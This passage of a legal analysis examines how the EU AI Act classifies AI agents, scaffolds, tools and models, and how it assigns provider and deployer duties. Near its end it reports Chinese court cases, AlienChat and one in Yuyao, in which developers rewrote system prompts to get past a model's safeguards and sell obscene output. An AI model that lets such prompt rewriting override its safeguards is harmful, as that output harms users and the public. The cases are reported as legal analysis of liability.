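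The Act's definition gives the same results for Cases B and C as the OECD's. But recital 12 would probably exclude the recruitment pipeline in Case C if its builders replaced the trained models with a fixed list of keywords to look for in each CV, even though the pipeline could treat applicants just as unfairly.

### Scaffolds and tools supplied without a model

If the founders publish their scaffold as source code and leave users to connect a model, then on the reading above they have not supplied an AI system. The scaffold resembles what the Commission calls basic data processing, which involves no "learning, reasoning or modelling" at any stage. The AI system exists only once somebody connects a model. A company that does this may take on the duties of a provider, while the Act's duties for professional users do not apply to a hobbyist who does it at home. In either case, the founders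 have no duties under the definition, even though they wrote the agent's instructions and chose its tools and permissions.

The result could change if the scaffold contains a trained component, for example a small model that recognises malicious commands or picks out relevant notes from the agent's memory. Such a component infers in the Act's sense. Under Poretschkin and Naeven's rule, it would bring the whole scaffold within the definition, even without a language model.

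Default settings might also matter. A developer could publish a scaffold that is already set to use a particular company's model, so that it works as an agent as soon as the user enters an account key. A regulator could reasonably regard this scaffold as a complete AI system with one remote part, or as software that still lacks the part that makes it AI. The Commission's guidelines do not address this arrangement.

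Coding agents can now write scaffolds, and these do not fit the wording of Recital 12, which excludes rules defined "solely by natural persons". Such a scaffold is still a fixed program that learns and infers nothing when it runs, and it would be odd if two identical programs had a different legal status because a person wrote one and an agent wrote the other. But the Commission focuses on how developers build a system, so it is not frivolous to argue that who or what wrote the scaffold matters.

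Tools are easier to classify, because each one can be tested separately. A browser, a command line or an ordinary database is conventional software, and the Commission gives database management as an example of basic data processing. A translation model or an image recogniser is an AI system once it has an interface, whether or not an agent calls it. A weather service would probably count as AI if its forecast comes entirely from a trained model, but the Commission would exclude one that uses machine learning only to speed up a physics-based forecast.

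A command line contains no AI, but it lets an agent delete a company's files. The Act addresses this danger mainly by regulating the finished system. Article 25(4), as amended in 2026 (text on EUR-Lex), also requires anyone who supplies tools, services or components for a high-risk AI system to make a written agreement with the system's provider. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply.

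This duty applies whether or not the component is itself an AI system, so in principle it covers bare scaffolds and command-line tools. But it has two large gaps. It applies only if the finished system is high-risk, and it exempts suppliers who release components other than general-purpose models to the public under a free and open-source licence. A popular open-source scaffold could therefore be part of many high-risk agents without its developers having any duty under this article.

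Other EU laws may still apply to such software. Nannini and colleagues list several that apply to agent providers alongside the AI Act, including the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive.

### The dispute over whether agents always qualify

In September 2025, Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how the Act would regulate agents and whether the Commission planned a dedicated strategy for them, according to *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2025), an article for the news service MLex. He cited risks from misuse, autonomous operation and interactions between systems, and pointed to rapid releases by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

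Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, then shared what the Commission called "preliminary observations", which did not satisfy Lagodinsky. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported in November that Lagodinsky had asked for clarification and warned that the current definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The Commission said it would monitor developments and might act further. Virkkunen described agents as "mainly" having elements of general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex's undated report *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*.

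The European Commission gives a fuller answer on its AI Act Service Desk, a website that helps companies interpret the law. The trade association techUK (2026) reported on this guidance in late August 2026. The Commission says that an agent "typically" contains a general-purpose model and constitutes an AI system, since it usually has some form of interface. It says it cannot be more precise because "AI agent" has no legal definition and people use the term for different things, but it considers the existing definitions "sufficient to cover AI agents". The service desk still describes its views as "only preliminary", a phrase Nannini and colleagues quoted in April.

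Nannini and colleagues write that an agent "satisfies every element" of the Act's definition. They read the clause on autonomy as covering both agents that ask for confirmation at every step and agents that never ask. They say the clause on influencing environments describes what separates an agent from a model that only writes text, since an agent can use tools to change things outside itself.

The two positions are close and differ mainly over what counts as an agent. The Commission's minimum description is something that takes in input from its environment, processes it and acts on the result. An office program that copies invoice totals into a ledger by fixed rules fits that description, and a vendor might well sell it as an agent, but it infers nothing and recital 12 excludes it. A model with no interface is not an AI system either, although people sometimes call such models agents.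 Nannini and colleagues include planning and tool use in their description of an agent, and the systems they have in mind are mostly built on language models. It is safe to say that those systems always, rather than typically, meet the Act's definition of an AI system.

Lagodinsky's warning about autonomous actions is harder to support from the text. The Act requires only that outputs "can influence" an environment, and a model's request to delete a file does so once the scaffold carries it out. *Mind The Gap* (2026) accepts that the Act treats agentic systems as AI systems, but criticises the Act's reliance on an intended purpose and on misuse that a provider can reasonably foresee. An agent chooses its steps toward a goal as it runs, so its developer cannot foresee them individually.

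Bertuzzi also describes the dispute as one about whether the Act's risk-based regime always applies to agents. Doubts on this point are stronger, since the Act places no requirements on most AI systems. Still, meeting the definition has some consequences for the founders in Case A. They must support AI literacy among their staff, follow transparency rules if their agent deals with people or generates content, and obey the Act's bans. The Commission considers the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities particularly relevant to agents, and says compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design.

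The 2026 amendments added a ban on supplying AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the ban can apply even if the provider never intended this use, as long as the system lacks adequate safeguards and its design makes such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome without significant technical modification. For this one kind of harm, the Act's rules depend on what a system can do as well as on what its provider says it is for. The Act has no comparable rule on what the founders' agent may delete, install or send from a customer's computer, unless the agent counts as high-risk.

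## The line between model and system, and where a scaffold falls

The founders' agent in Case A is an AI system, but it runs on a general-purpose AI model (GPAI model), for which the AI Act sets separate duties. It therefore matters whether each part of an agent belongs to the model or only to the system around it.

The provider of a GPAI model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

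The line also affects who enforces the rules. Only the European Commission can enforce the duties on models, and it has been able to impose fines since August 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models that reached the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. National authorities help supervise AI systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents complicate how these authorities and the Commission's AI Office divide the work.

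Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the rules for GPAI models continue to apply when someone builds a model into a product. A company that sells an agent built on its own model therefore has the duties of both a model provider and a system provider.

### General-purpose models and general-purpose systems

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into many systems or applications. The definition applies however the model reaches the market. It mentions but does not require self-supervised training on large amounts of data, in which a model learns by predicting parts of that data.

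None of this is measurable, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion. The Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text (including code) or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

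The 10^23 figure is one-hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. It comes from recital 98, which mentions models with at least a billion parameters. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, and a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data typically takes 10^23 operations. A model with ten times as many parameters would reach that figure with about a tenth of the data.

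The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" and allows exceptions in both directions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations exceeds the compute threshold and generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. A model below the threshold still counts as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

The open-weight model in Case B was trained with 3×10^25 operations, 300 times the figure. Each of the four models in the recruitment pipeline is at 40 times the figure, but a model that could only extract dates from CVs would fail the generality test at any size.

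Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own". A model becomes a system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A text box that passes questions to the model and displays the answers is enough.

Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as an AI system that is based on a GPAI model and can serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into other systems. The founders' agent fits this definition because a customer can have it both answer email and repair software. But a general-purpose AI system is still a system, so supplying one does not bring the duties of a model provider.

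### The missing definition of "AI model"

Article 3(63) defines a GPAI model as a kind of AI model, but the Act never defines "AI model". Sun and colleagues found the same gap in many of the documents they reviewed. Those documents define models only by their relationship to systems, or define a subtype of model without defining the general term.

The Commission has not filled the gap. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) noted that the Commission's guidelines on AI systems do not distinguish them from GPAI models. The later guidelines on GPAI models interpret "model" broadly, because developers compress models, merge their weights and train new models on the outputs of old ones, making it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large initial training run, and any further development by the same provider is part of the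 same model. This settles whether a model is still the same model after further development, but not which parts of a product belong to it.

Developers also use the word "model" loosely. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but switched to "system card" with GPT-4, and that Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind still called its Gemini 3 Pro document a model card, although the document covered safety filtering in the product around the model.

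Sun and colleagues think that a company selling a model, its filters and a system prompt as one package is still a model provider, and that the filters are still parts of the system. They support a proposal by Chin and Holtman (2025) that developers should document what they consider a new model's boundaries to be. This would help customers, but a developer could draw the line in its own favour unless a regulator checked it.

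### A test based on trained parameters

Sun and colleagues propose a test for neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. A part belongs to the model if it is a component of the AI system and consists of trained parameters. They started with three properties that the OECD's 2024 memorandum associates with a model: it is a core component that the system uses for inference, its parameters change while developers are building it, and those parameters usually stay fixed afterwards. They reduced these properties to the test's two conditions after trying them on the parts of a typical language-model product.

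They also count the architecture, because weights cannot produce anything without a specification of how to combine them with an input.

The table applies the test to the main parts of a language-model product. A retrieval database holds documents, which the scaffold searches for passages to add to the model's input. An adapter is a small set of trained parameters that a developer adds to a model without changing its original weights. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which of them process each piece of input.

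| Part | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | No, but the weights need it | Yes |
| System prompt | Yes, if the product stores it | No | No |
| Retrieval database | Yes, if it is built into the product | No | No |
| Filter with hand-written rules | Yes | No | No |
| Filter that uses a trained classifier | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
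| Adapter | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts and router in a mixture-of-experts model | Yes | Yes | Yes, all as one model |

Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the system prompt is part of the AI system. In their discussion, they allow that a stored prompt can be a core component, but in their tables they treat it as an input rather than a component. Their definition of an AI system includes the configuration that connects its parts, which supports counting a stored prompt as a component. Either way, the prompt is outside the model, because it is text that someone wrote.

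They treat a mixture-of-experts model as one model because the experts and the router work together on a single inference and cannot do that job separately. An adapter belongs to the model for the same reason, since it is useless without the weights it adjusts. By this rule, the pipeline in Case C contains four models if each can do its own task without the others.

The rule also helps with trained filters, which Sun and colleagues leave as a "maybe". Suppose the founders train a small classifier to recognise dangerous commands. It consists of trained parameters, but it works without the language model, so it is better to treat it as a second model than as part of the first. The founders would then have made an AI model, though not a general-purpose one. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act regulates only general-purpose models as models, so the founders would have no model duties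 for the classifier.

The distinction between weights and databases has already mattered in privacy disputes. Sun and colleagues assign training data to the model, because it shapes the weights, and assign data that a product looks up while running to the system. The Italian data protection authority's 2023 order restricting ChatGPT applied to the service, although part of the complaint concerned personal data used in training. OpenAI made both the model and the service. If a different company had run the service, it could not have removed anything from the weights.

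Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had a database of faceprints and a separate algorithm for matching them. A settlement in the United States restricted access to the database but did not restrict the algorithm. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia did not accept that separation, and Clearview cannot operate there. Privacy law accounts for most of the difference, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but the case shows how much can depend on whether a regulator treats a product's parts separately.

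Other researchers propose classifying changes to a model by how much they alter it. Hacker and Holweg (2025), as cited by Sun and colleagues, would count system prompts and retrieval as "insubstantial" modifications and jailbreaking, which bypasses a model's safeguards, as substantial. Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) would compare a model's behaviour before and after a change. Sun and colleagues object that both proposals judge modifications to a model without first establishing what the model is.

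That objection is sound, but their test leaves out system prompts, which can change what a product does as much as fine-tuning can, as the AlienChat case suggests. A test based on behaviour would cover such prompts, but a purely behavioural one could also treat anyone who writes an effective prompt as a model maker, with duties to document training that somebody else carried out. The test based on trained parameters is easier to apply and assigns those duties to companies that can fulfil them.

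### Whether an agent's tools belong to the system

Sun and colleagues admit that they have not settled whether the tools available to an agent, or the data that a retrieval system uses, are part of the system. They do not expect every such question to have a correct answer until people in the field agree on more of the basic distinctions.

The founders' agent shows why it is difficult to decide which tools belong to the system. The agent comes with a command-line tool that the founders wrote, a customer may connect it to a company database, and its browser can open almost any website. If every tool were part of the system, it would grow whenever a customer added a connection, and it might include software belonging to people who have no dealings with the founders. But if the system excluded all tools, an assessor could examine the agent without considering the command line, its most dangerous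 feature.

Sun and colleagues also suggest that regulators should ask whether something is a separate unit with its own supplier and "locus of control". On that basis, the command-line tool would belong to the founders' system because they supply it and set its permissions. The customer's database would be a separate unit under the customer's control, and a public website would be part of the environment. Some tools are harder to classify, such as a search service that another company runs but the founders have switched on by default.

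Whether tools count as part of an AI system matters for the duties on systems. A company that has to test or document a high-risk system needs to know where that system ends, and a regulator needs to know this to judge whether a new tool has changed it. The question does not affect who has the duties of a model provider, because tools are outside the model either way, although a tool can contain a model of its own.

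Nannini and colleagues put less weight on classifying an agent's parts. They think a provider's basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and of the people it affects. A provider that did this would list the customer's database whether or not it was legally part of the system. The inventory would make it harder for a provider to leave out dangerous items, though it would not settle who is responsible for each one.

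### What the founders add in Case A

Nothing the founders have made contains trained parameters, so all of it is outside the model. The duties of a GPAI model provider therefore stay with the company that trained the model and do not apply to the founders.

Even a more powerful scaffold, one that let the agent run for days, start hundreds of copies of itself and make payments, would leave the model unchanged. But if the founders trained a small adapter to make the agent's emails more polite, they would alter the model. Whether that made them the provider of a new model would depend on the Commission's test for fine-tuning. That question does not arise when they only give the agent a command line, because the model stays the same.

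Yet the founders' additions let the model act. Their scaffold runs the model's commands and determines which files the agent can reach, whether it has to ask permission and whether anyone can stop it.

Giving the founders a model provider's duties would make little sense. They cannot summarise training data they have never seen, and the model's developer already has a copyright policy. They can control the agent's permissions, which are a matter for rules on systems. Sun and colleagues recommend that legislators who find a technical term too narrow should widen the law explicitly rather than redefine the term. On that view, a law meant to govern scaffolds should contain duties for scaffolds rather than stretch the word "model" to include them.

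### Evaluating models with tools and scaffolds

One could reply that the rules on models already deal with scaffolds indirectly, because developers of the most capable models have to consider how other people will use them. The details are in the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (cited here from the Future of Life Institute's online edition), which covers models with systemic risk. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act.

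The chapter applies to models and "not AI systems", but under its recitals developers should consider the surrounding system as far as they can reasonably foresee it, including the system's architecture, other software that may contain the model, and the computing power available when the model runs. The glossary treats versions of a model with access to different tools as versions of the same model. Developers must also consider the model's ability to use tools and operate autonomously, its access to tools and to other AI systems, and the level of human oversight.

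The chapter thus takes a wider view of the model than the test based on trained parameters does. It asks developers to include the system prompt when they report to the AI Office on how they intend the model to behave. The two views are compatible because a regulator can require information about things outside a model to assess the model's risks. Tools in a product can therefore affect the model developer's duties even though they are not part of the model.

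The most direct requirement is for evaluations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do so that a test does not underestimate it. The elicitation effort must match the capabilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the developer expects customers to use it. Suitable measures include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra computation while the model is running.

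A developer that wanted to know whether its model could carry out a cyberattack would give it a command line and a target network and run it in a loop, as well as asking it questions about hacking. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Code as requiring developers to examine how a model behaves as an agent that takes a sequence of actions towards a goal.

Developers also have to monitor their models after release. The Code's suggestions include collecting feedback from users, talking to people the model affects, and searching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use. A developer that runs its own products on the model has to monitor the model inside them. The European Commission has also begun to contract outside experts, and a recent call for tenders includes work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

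### How much a model's developer can foresee

The Code's approach works best for questions about the most a model can do, because a developer can answer them without predicting every scaffold. If its own test scaffold is at least as good as any that customers will write, its results give an upper limit on the model's abilities in their products. The founders' agent is also easy to foresee in outline, because browsers and command lines are standard tools and model developers sell coding agents themselves.

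The limit holds only until someone writes a better scaffold. The Code partly allows for this by requiring a safety margin for later improvements and for tests that underestimate a model. Developers must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for considering a model acceptable would no longer hold. A new scaffold that let an agent work much longer without help might be such a condition, if the developer learned of it.

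Predicting what an agent will do in a particular setting is much harder. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model operates with a particular architecture, set of tools and environment. They argue that work on those risks has to continue after deployment, and that the model's developer cannot complete it alone.

In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial, the agent lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to employees who asked for them. Anthropic later tried again with better models and oversight, including a second agent that acted as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. When the same system was then tried at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation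 5 and ordered live fish.

This was one system in two workplaces, so it cannot show how often such failures occur, and the losses were small. But it is evidence against the view that testing by the model's developer is enough. Anthropic knew the model, the task and the tools, and had watched the system perform well before the workplace and the people dealing with it changed. A developer knows far less about the thousands of agents that its customers build. The Code allows for this by having developers describe how their models fit into AI systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information".

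The evaluations are also limited to systemic risks. The Code names four that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must look for other risks of comparable scale, but an agent that deletes one customer's accounts because it misread an instruction would not normally count. A developer could therefore follow the Code fully without testing for the failure that the founders' customers are most likely to encounter.

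The evaluations are also required only for models with systemic risk. If the founders switched to a cheaper model trained with 10^24 operations, its provider would normally have only the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and nobody would have to test the model with tools. The Commission could still classify that model as having systemic risk, and it says autonomy and tool use can be decisive. The provider would then have the extra duties, even if somebody else's scaffold had made the model more dangerous.

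If another company fine-tunes a model with a large amount of additional compute, the Commission accepts that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how the systemic risk will change, and it moves duties to the company that did the fine-tuning. A scaffold can also change what a model can do in ways its provider did not foresee. But the Commission's threshold is measured in training compute, and writing a scaffold uses none, so a scaffold can never reach it, however much it changes the model's capabilities.

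Some of this difference is justified. Model developers have more expertise and money than a two-person firm, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that some protections are more reliable in the model than in every product built on it. Stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data is one example. But only the people who build or run an agent can limit which folders it can delete.

Rules on systems would have to provide those limits, and it is uncertain how well they will. *Ahead of the Curve*, a report that Amin Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet wrote for the think tank The Future Society in June 2025, examined how the Act applies to agents. Nannini and colleagues quote The Future Society's conclusion that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Gardhouse and colleagues build on the report when they discuss the Act's definitions.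 Oueslati co-wrote both works and Gardhouse also works at The Future Society, so the agreement between the two works is not independent confirmation.

Nannini and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about the standards. They expect the cybersecurity standard to address where a system should enforce limits on an agent's privileges, and they favour enforcing them outside the generative model, which in the founders' product means in the scaffold. But these standards set out how to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so they would not require the founders to restrict the command line in an agent that is not high-risk.

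## Who is responsible for an agent built from several suppliers' parts

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and a company's role depends mainly on what it supplies under its own name. The founders in Case A are the provider of the whole agent, even though they did not train the model, because they assembled the agent and sell it as their product. Their business customers are deployers. Both roles can change after the sale, and some companies that supply parts of an agent hold neither role.

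### Providers and deployers

Under the AI Act, a provider supplies a system or model under its own name or trademark, and a deployer uses a system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The 2026 amendments did not change these definitions, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

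Only an AI system can have a deployer. Hacker and Holweg (2026) point out in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* that a company can place a model on the market but cannot put one into service. A business that uses an agent is therefore the agent's deployer and has no separate role for the model inside it.

*KI-Agenten und KI-Verordnung*, from the German law blog Digitalisierung & Recht, applies these definitions to common arrangements. A company that buys a finished agent is usually just a deployer. A company that builds an agent on someone else's model and offers it to customers under its own name is a provider. If it builds the agent for its own staff, it is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service includes the company's own first use.

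Who supervises an agent also depends on who made its parts. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises an AI system if the same corporate group made both the system and its general-purpose model, with some exceptions, according to recital 31 of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The founders are not part of the model developer's group, so a national authority supervises their agent while the Commission supervises the model. If the developer sold an identical agent, the AI Office would normally supervise both.

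### How a customer becomes a provider

Article 25(1) turns a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party into the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service. The companies involved can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
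- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. If a provider assessed a high-risk recruitment agent only as an aid to human recruiters, a customer that let the agent reject applicants without review would probably be making a substantial modification.

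All three situations in Article 25(1) result in a high-risk system. A company that adds ten new tools to an ordinary office agent therefore does not become a provider under Article 25(1) as long as the agent stays outside the high-risk categories, however dangerous the tools are.

For agents, the change of purpose is the most likely route. Digitalisierung & Recht calls it the real trap and gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose agent to sift and assess job applications. The rule's wording does not clearly cover this example, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation, which a customer cannot rewrite. One could therefore read the rule as covering only companies that market the agent again for a new purpose. Hacker and Holweg read it more broadly, so that a general-purpose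 system becomes high-risk if someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. Their reading fits the rule's explicit mention of deployers, who normally use systems rather than market them. But the Act does not specify how much use is enough, for example whether a manager who pastes three CVs into an office agent has changed its purpose on the company's behalf.

The rule also applies only if the agent was not high-risk when the customer got it. If it was already high-risk, the seller had a high-risk provider's duties from the start, and the customer is still only a deployer.

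### What the original provider still owes

When a customer becomes the provider of a system, Article 25(2) releases the original provider from that role for that specific system, but the original provider must still cooperate closely with the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. Article 25(5) preserves trade secrets and intellectual property rights, which gives the original provider some grounds for refusing a request.

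Gardhouse and colleagues think this duty partly addresses a problem, since a company that adapts an agent depends on information that only earlier suppliers have. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The founders could say this in their terms of service. A customer that used the agent to rank job applicants anyway would have all the duties of a high-risk provider but no right under Article 25(2) to the founders' documentation.

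The exception is defensible because, without it, a two-person firm might have to help any customer that used its product in a way the firm had forbidden. But forbidding a use in the terms of service does not prevent it, and the job applicants are no safer if the only company legally responsible for the agent cannot find out how it works.

The exception is also badly drafted. Under it, none of "this paragraph" applies, including the sentence that releases the original provider. Taken literally, the exception would leave an original provider that had ruled out high-risk use as a provider of the altered system. But it mentions only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation, so the legislators probably meant to remove only that duty.

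### Suppliers of tools and components

A company that sells a browser tool or a payment connection is neither the provider nor the deployer of an agent that uses it. Article 25(4) covers such a company only through the written agreement that providers of high-risk systems must make with their suppliers, who also include suppliers of models and complete AI systems. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts with suppliers of tools, services and components, which would help small firms with little bargaining power.

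This is a duty to make a contract. It does not require the browser tool to be secure or its supplier to test it with an agent. The supplier of a general-purpose model, by contrast, must give information to companies that build on the model, whether or not their products are high-risk.

The article exempts free and open-source components, which protects volunteers who could not negotiate with everyone who downloads their code. A company that charges for an equivalent closed-source tool still needs an agreement with each provider that uses the tool in a high-risk system.

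A separate exemption in Article 2(12) covers complete AI systems released under free and open-source licences. It does not apply to high-risk systems, or to systems that fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules. If the founders gave away their whole agent under an open licence, they would still have to comply with the transparency rules wherever the agent interacted with people.

### Case A with four parties

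Suppose a separate company supplies the browser tool in the founders' agent, and an accounting firm buys the agent for office work. Later the firm starts using it to rank job applicants. The table applies if the agent was not high-risk when the founders sold it and the firm's new use counts as a change of purpose.

| Party | Duties during office work | Duties when the firm ranks applicants |
|---|---|---|
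| Model company | Provider of the model: documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary, and risk evaluation if the model has systemic risk | The same, plus a written agreement with the new provider |
| Founders | Provider of the agent: transparency, staff literacy, compliance with the bans | No longer the provider of this firm's system; must cooperate unless they ruled out high-risk use |
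| Browser company | None | A written agreement, unless the tool is open-source |
| Accounting firm | Deployer: staff literacy, some labelling of AI content, compliance with the bans | Provider and deployer of a high-risk system |

Until the high-risk duties start in December 2027, the founders' transparency duties matter most. The founders must design the agent so that people who interact with it directly know that it is an AI system. Hacker and Holweg assign this duty to whoever wraps the model in a scaffold. They interpret "directly" narrowly, so a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI system, but an agent that emails a restaurant does not have to. The Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2026 appear stricter about what an agent must disclose. Digitalisierung & Recht, drawing on early analyses, reports that an agent acting for someone should also disclose whom it represents, and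 that a label such as "assistant" is not enough.

None of the four parties has a specific duty under the Act to stop the agent from deleting the accounting firm's files during office work. If a system is high-risk, its deployer must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor it, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties don't apply to deployers of other systems.

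Once the firm ranks applicants, it has more duties than any of the suppliers, even though it knows the least about the agent. It must show that the agent meets the requirements for high-risk systems, although it built none of the parts and may have no contract with the model company or the browser company. Article 25(4) requires written agreements with both, which the firm would have to negotiate after the fact. The firm could also argue that the founders owe it such an agreement because they supply an AI system that it uses in a high-risk one. Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers who ruled out high-risk use, and the Act does not explain how to reconcile this with the exception in Article 25(2).

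### An agent assembled at home

A private person who buys a finished agent for personal use is not a deployer, and the duties stay with the seller. Digitalisierung & Recht illustrates this with Grok Bot, an xAI agent that began making phone calls for users in the United States in November 2026. xAI's terms make the user the "caller of record" and solely responsible for the calls. But under the AI Act, a private user would have no deployer duties, and the provider would have to ensure that the agent identified itself as AI.

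If the same person builds the agent at home, there is no seller. She might download an open-source scaffold, connect it to a leading model through her own account and add a tool for making phone calls. The model company still has its duties for the model. The scaffold's developers have no duties if they supplied only fixed code, and the phone company has none because the agent is not high-risk.

It is unclear whether she is the provider of her own agent. Article 2(10) exempts private individuals from the duties of deployers but does not mention those of providers. The definition of a provider includes natural persons, and putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. Read literally, these definitions could make her a provider, with a duty to design the agent so that it tells people they are talking to a machine. But a provider must act "under its own name or trademark",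 which hardly describes someone who never supplies the agent to anyone else. If she is not a provider, nobody has to make the agent disclose that it is AI when it phones a restaurant.

The exemption covers only purely personal use. Digitalisierung & Recht considers that the Act already applies if someone uses an agent for a club.

### An agent that picks a new tool while running

Suppose the founders' agent needs to send a text message, finds a messaging service online and connects to it. If the agent is doing office work, this changes nobody's role. The agent has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no baseline for judging whether the connection is a substantial modification. The messaging company has no duties under the Act.

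In a high-risk agent, one problem is whether the same step counts as a substantial modification. It does not count if the founders planned for it by assessing the agent as able to choose among listed messaging services. It could count if they never considered new tools and the change affects the agent's compliance. Nannini and colleagues regard the boundary between expected adaptation and substantial modification as one of the main difficulties that agents create for the Act. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

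It is also unclear who made the modification. Article 25(1) refers to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party, and an agent is none of these. A regulator might attribute the new tool to the customer if the customer had switched on a setting that lets the agent add tools. If the setting was on by default, holding the founders responsible would make more sense, because they chose the default and remain the provider.

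The other problem is that Article 25(4) requires a written agreement with the suppliers of tools that a high-risk system uses, as well as tools built into it. The founders cannot sign a contract with a company that their agent finds while running, so to comply they would have to restrict the agent to open-source tools and suppliers with whom they already had agreements. This gives them a reason to keep a fixed list of tools, which is a sensible safety measure for any agent, though the Act encourages it only for high-risk ones.

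### The AlienChat case

Two recent Chinese criminal cases show how courts can assign responsibility when one company's software controls another company's model. Both arose under a law on obscene material rather than an AI statute. In each case, the developers had changed the model's behaviour mainly through instructions.

AlienChat was a companionship app whose users chatted with AI characters. According to the Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026), the developers connected it to a foreign language model and rewrote the system prompt to get past the model's moral limits. They promoted the app with a ranking of popular characters and rewards for their creators. The app had more than 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid, and took in more than 3.63 million yuan. Police experts examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users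 and classified 3,618 (29%) as obscene. The obscene chats came from 141 of the 150 users.

In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted two developers of making obscene material for profit, and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Both appealed. At a hearing in January 2026, the appeal court adjourned the case to consider whether it needed expert evidence on the technology, as Yicai's *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* reported. In a final decision on 3 December 2026, the appeal court changed the offence to "making and disseminating" obscene material and left the sentences unchanged.

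The name of the offence was disputed throughout the case. Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (*Beijing News*), reports that the police recommended a charge of making obscene material but prosecutors charged the developers with disseminating it. The trial court chose "making", largely because of the system prompts. A charge of dissemination would treat the developers as distributors of text that a model and its users had produced, whereas "making" treats them as its producers, although they did not train the model or type the users' messages. The appeal court added dissemination but kept "making", which left in place the view that a person can make a model's output by writing its instructions. The early reports of the result came from a defendant's family and a defence lawyer and do not give the court's reasons.

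The Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes a similar case in Yuyao, in eastern China. Six people rewrote system prompts to break a model's safeguards, added character profiles and an image generator, and sold access. The service produced more than 370,000 still images. The defendants pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. It sentenced them to between three years and one month and three years and ten months in prison, and nobody appealed.

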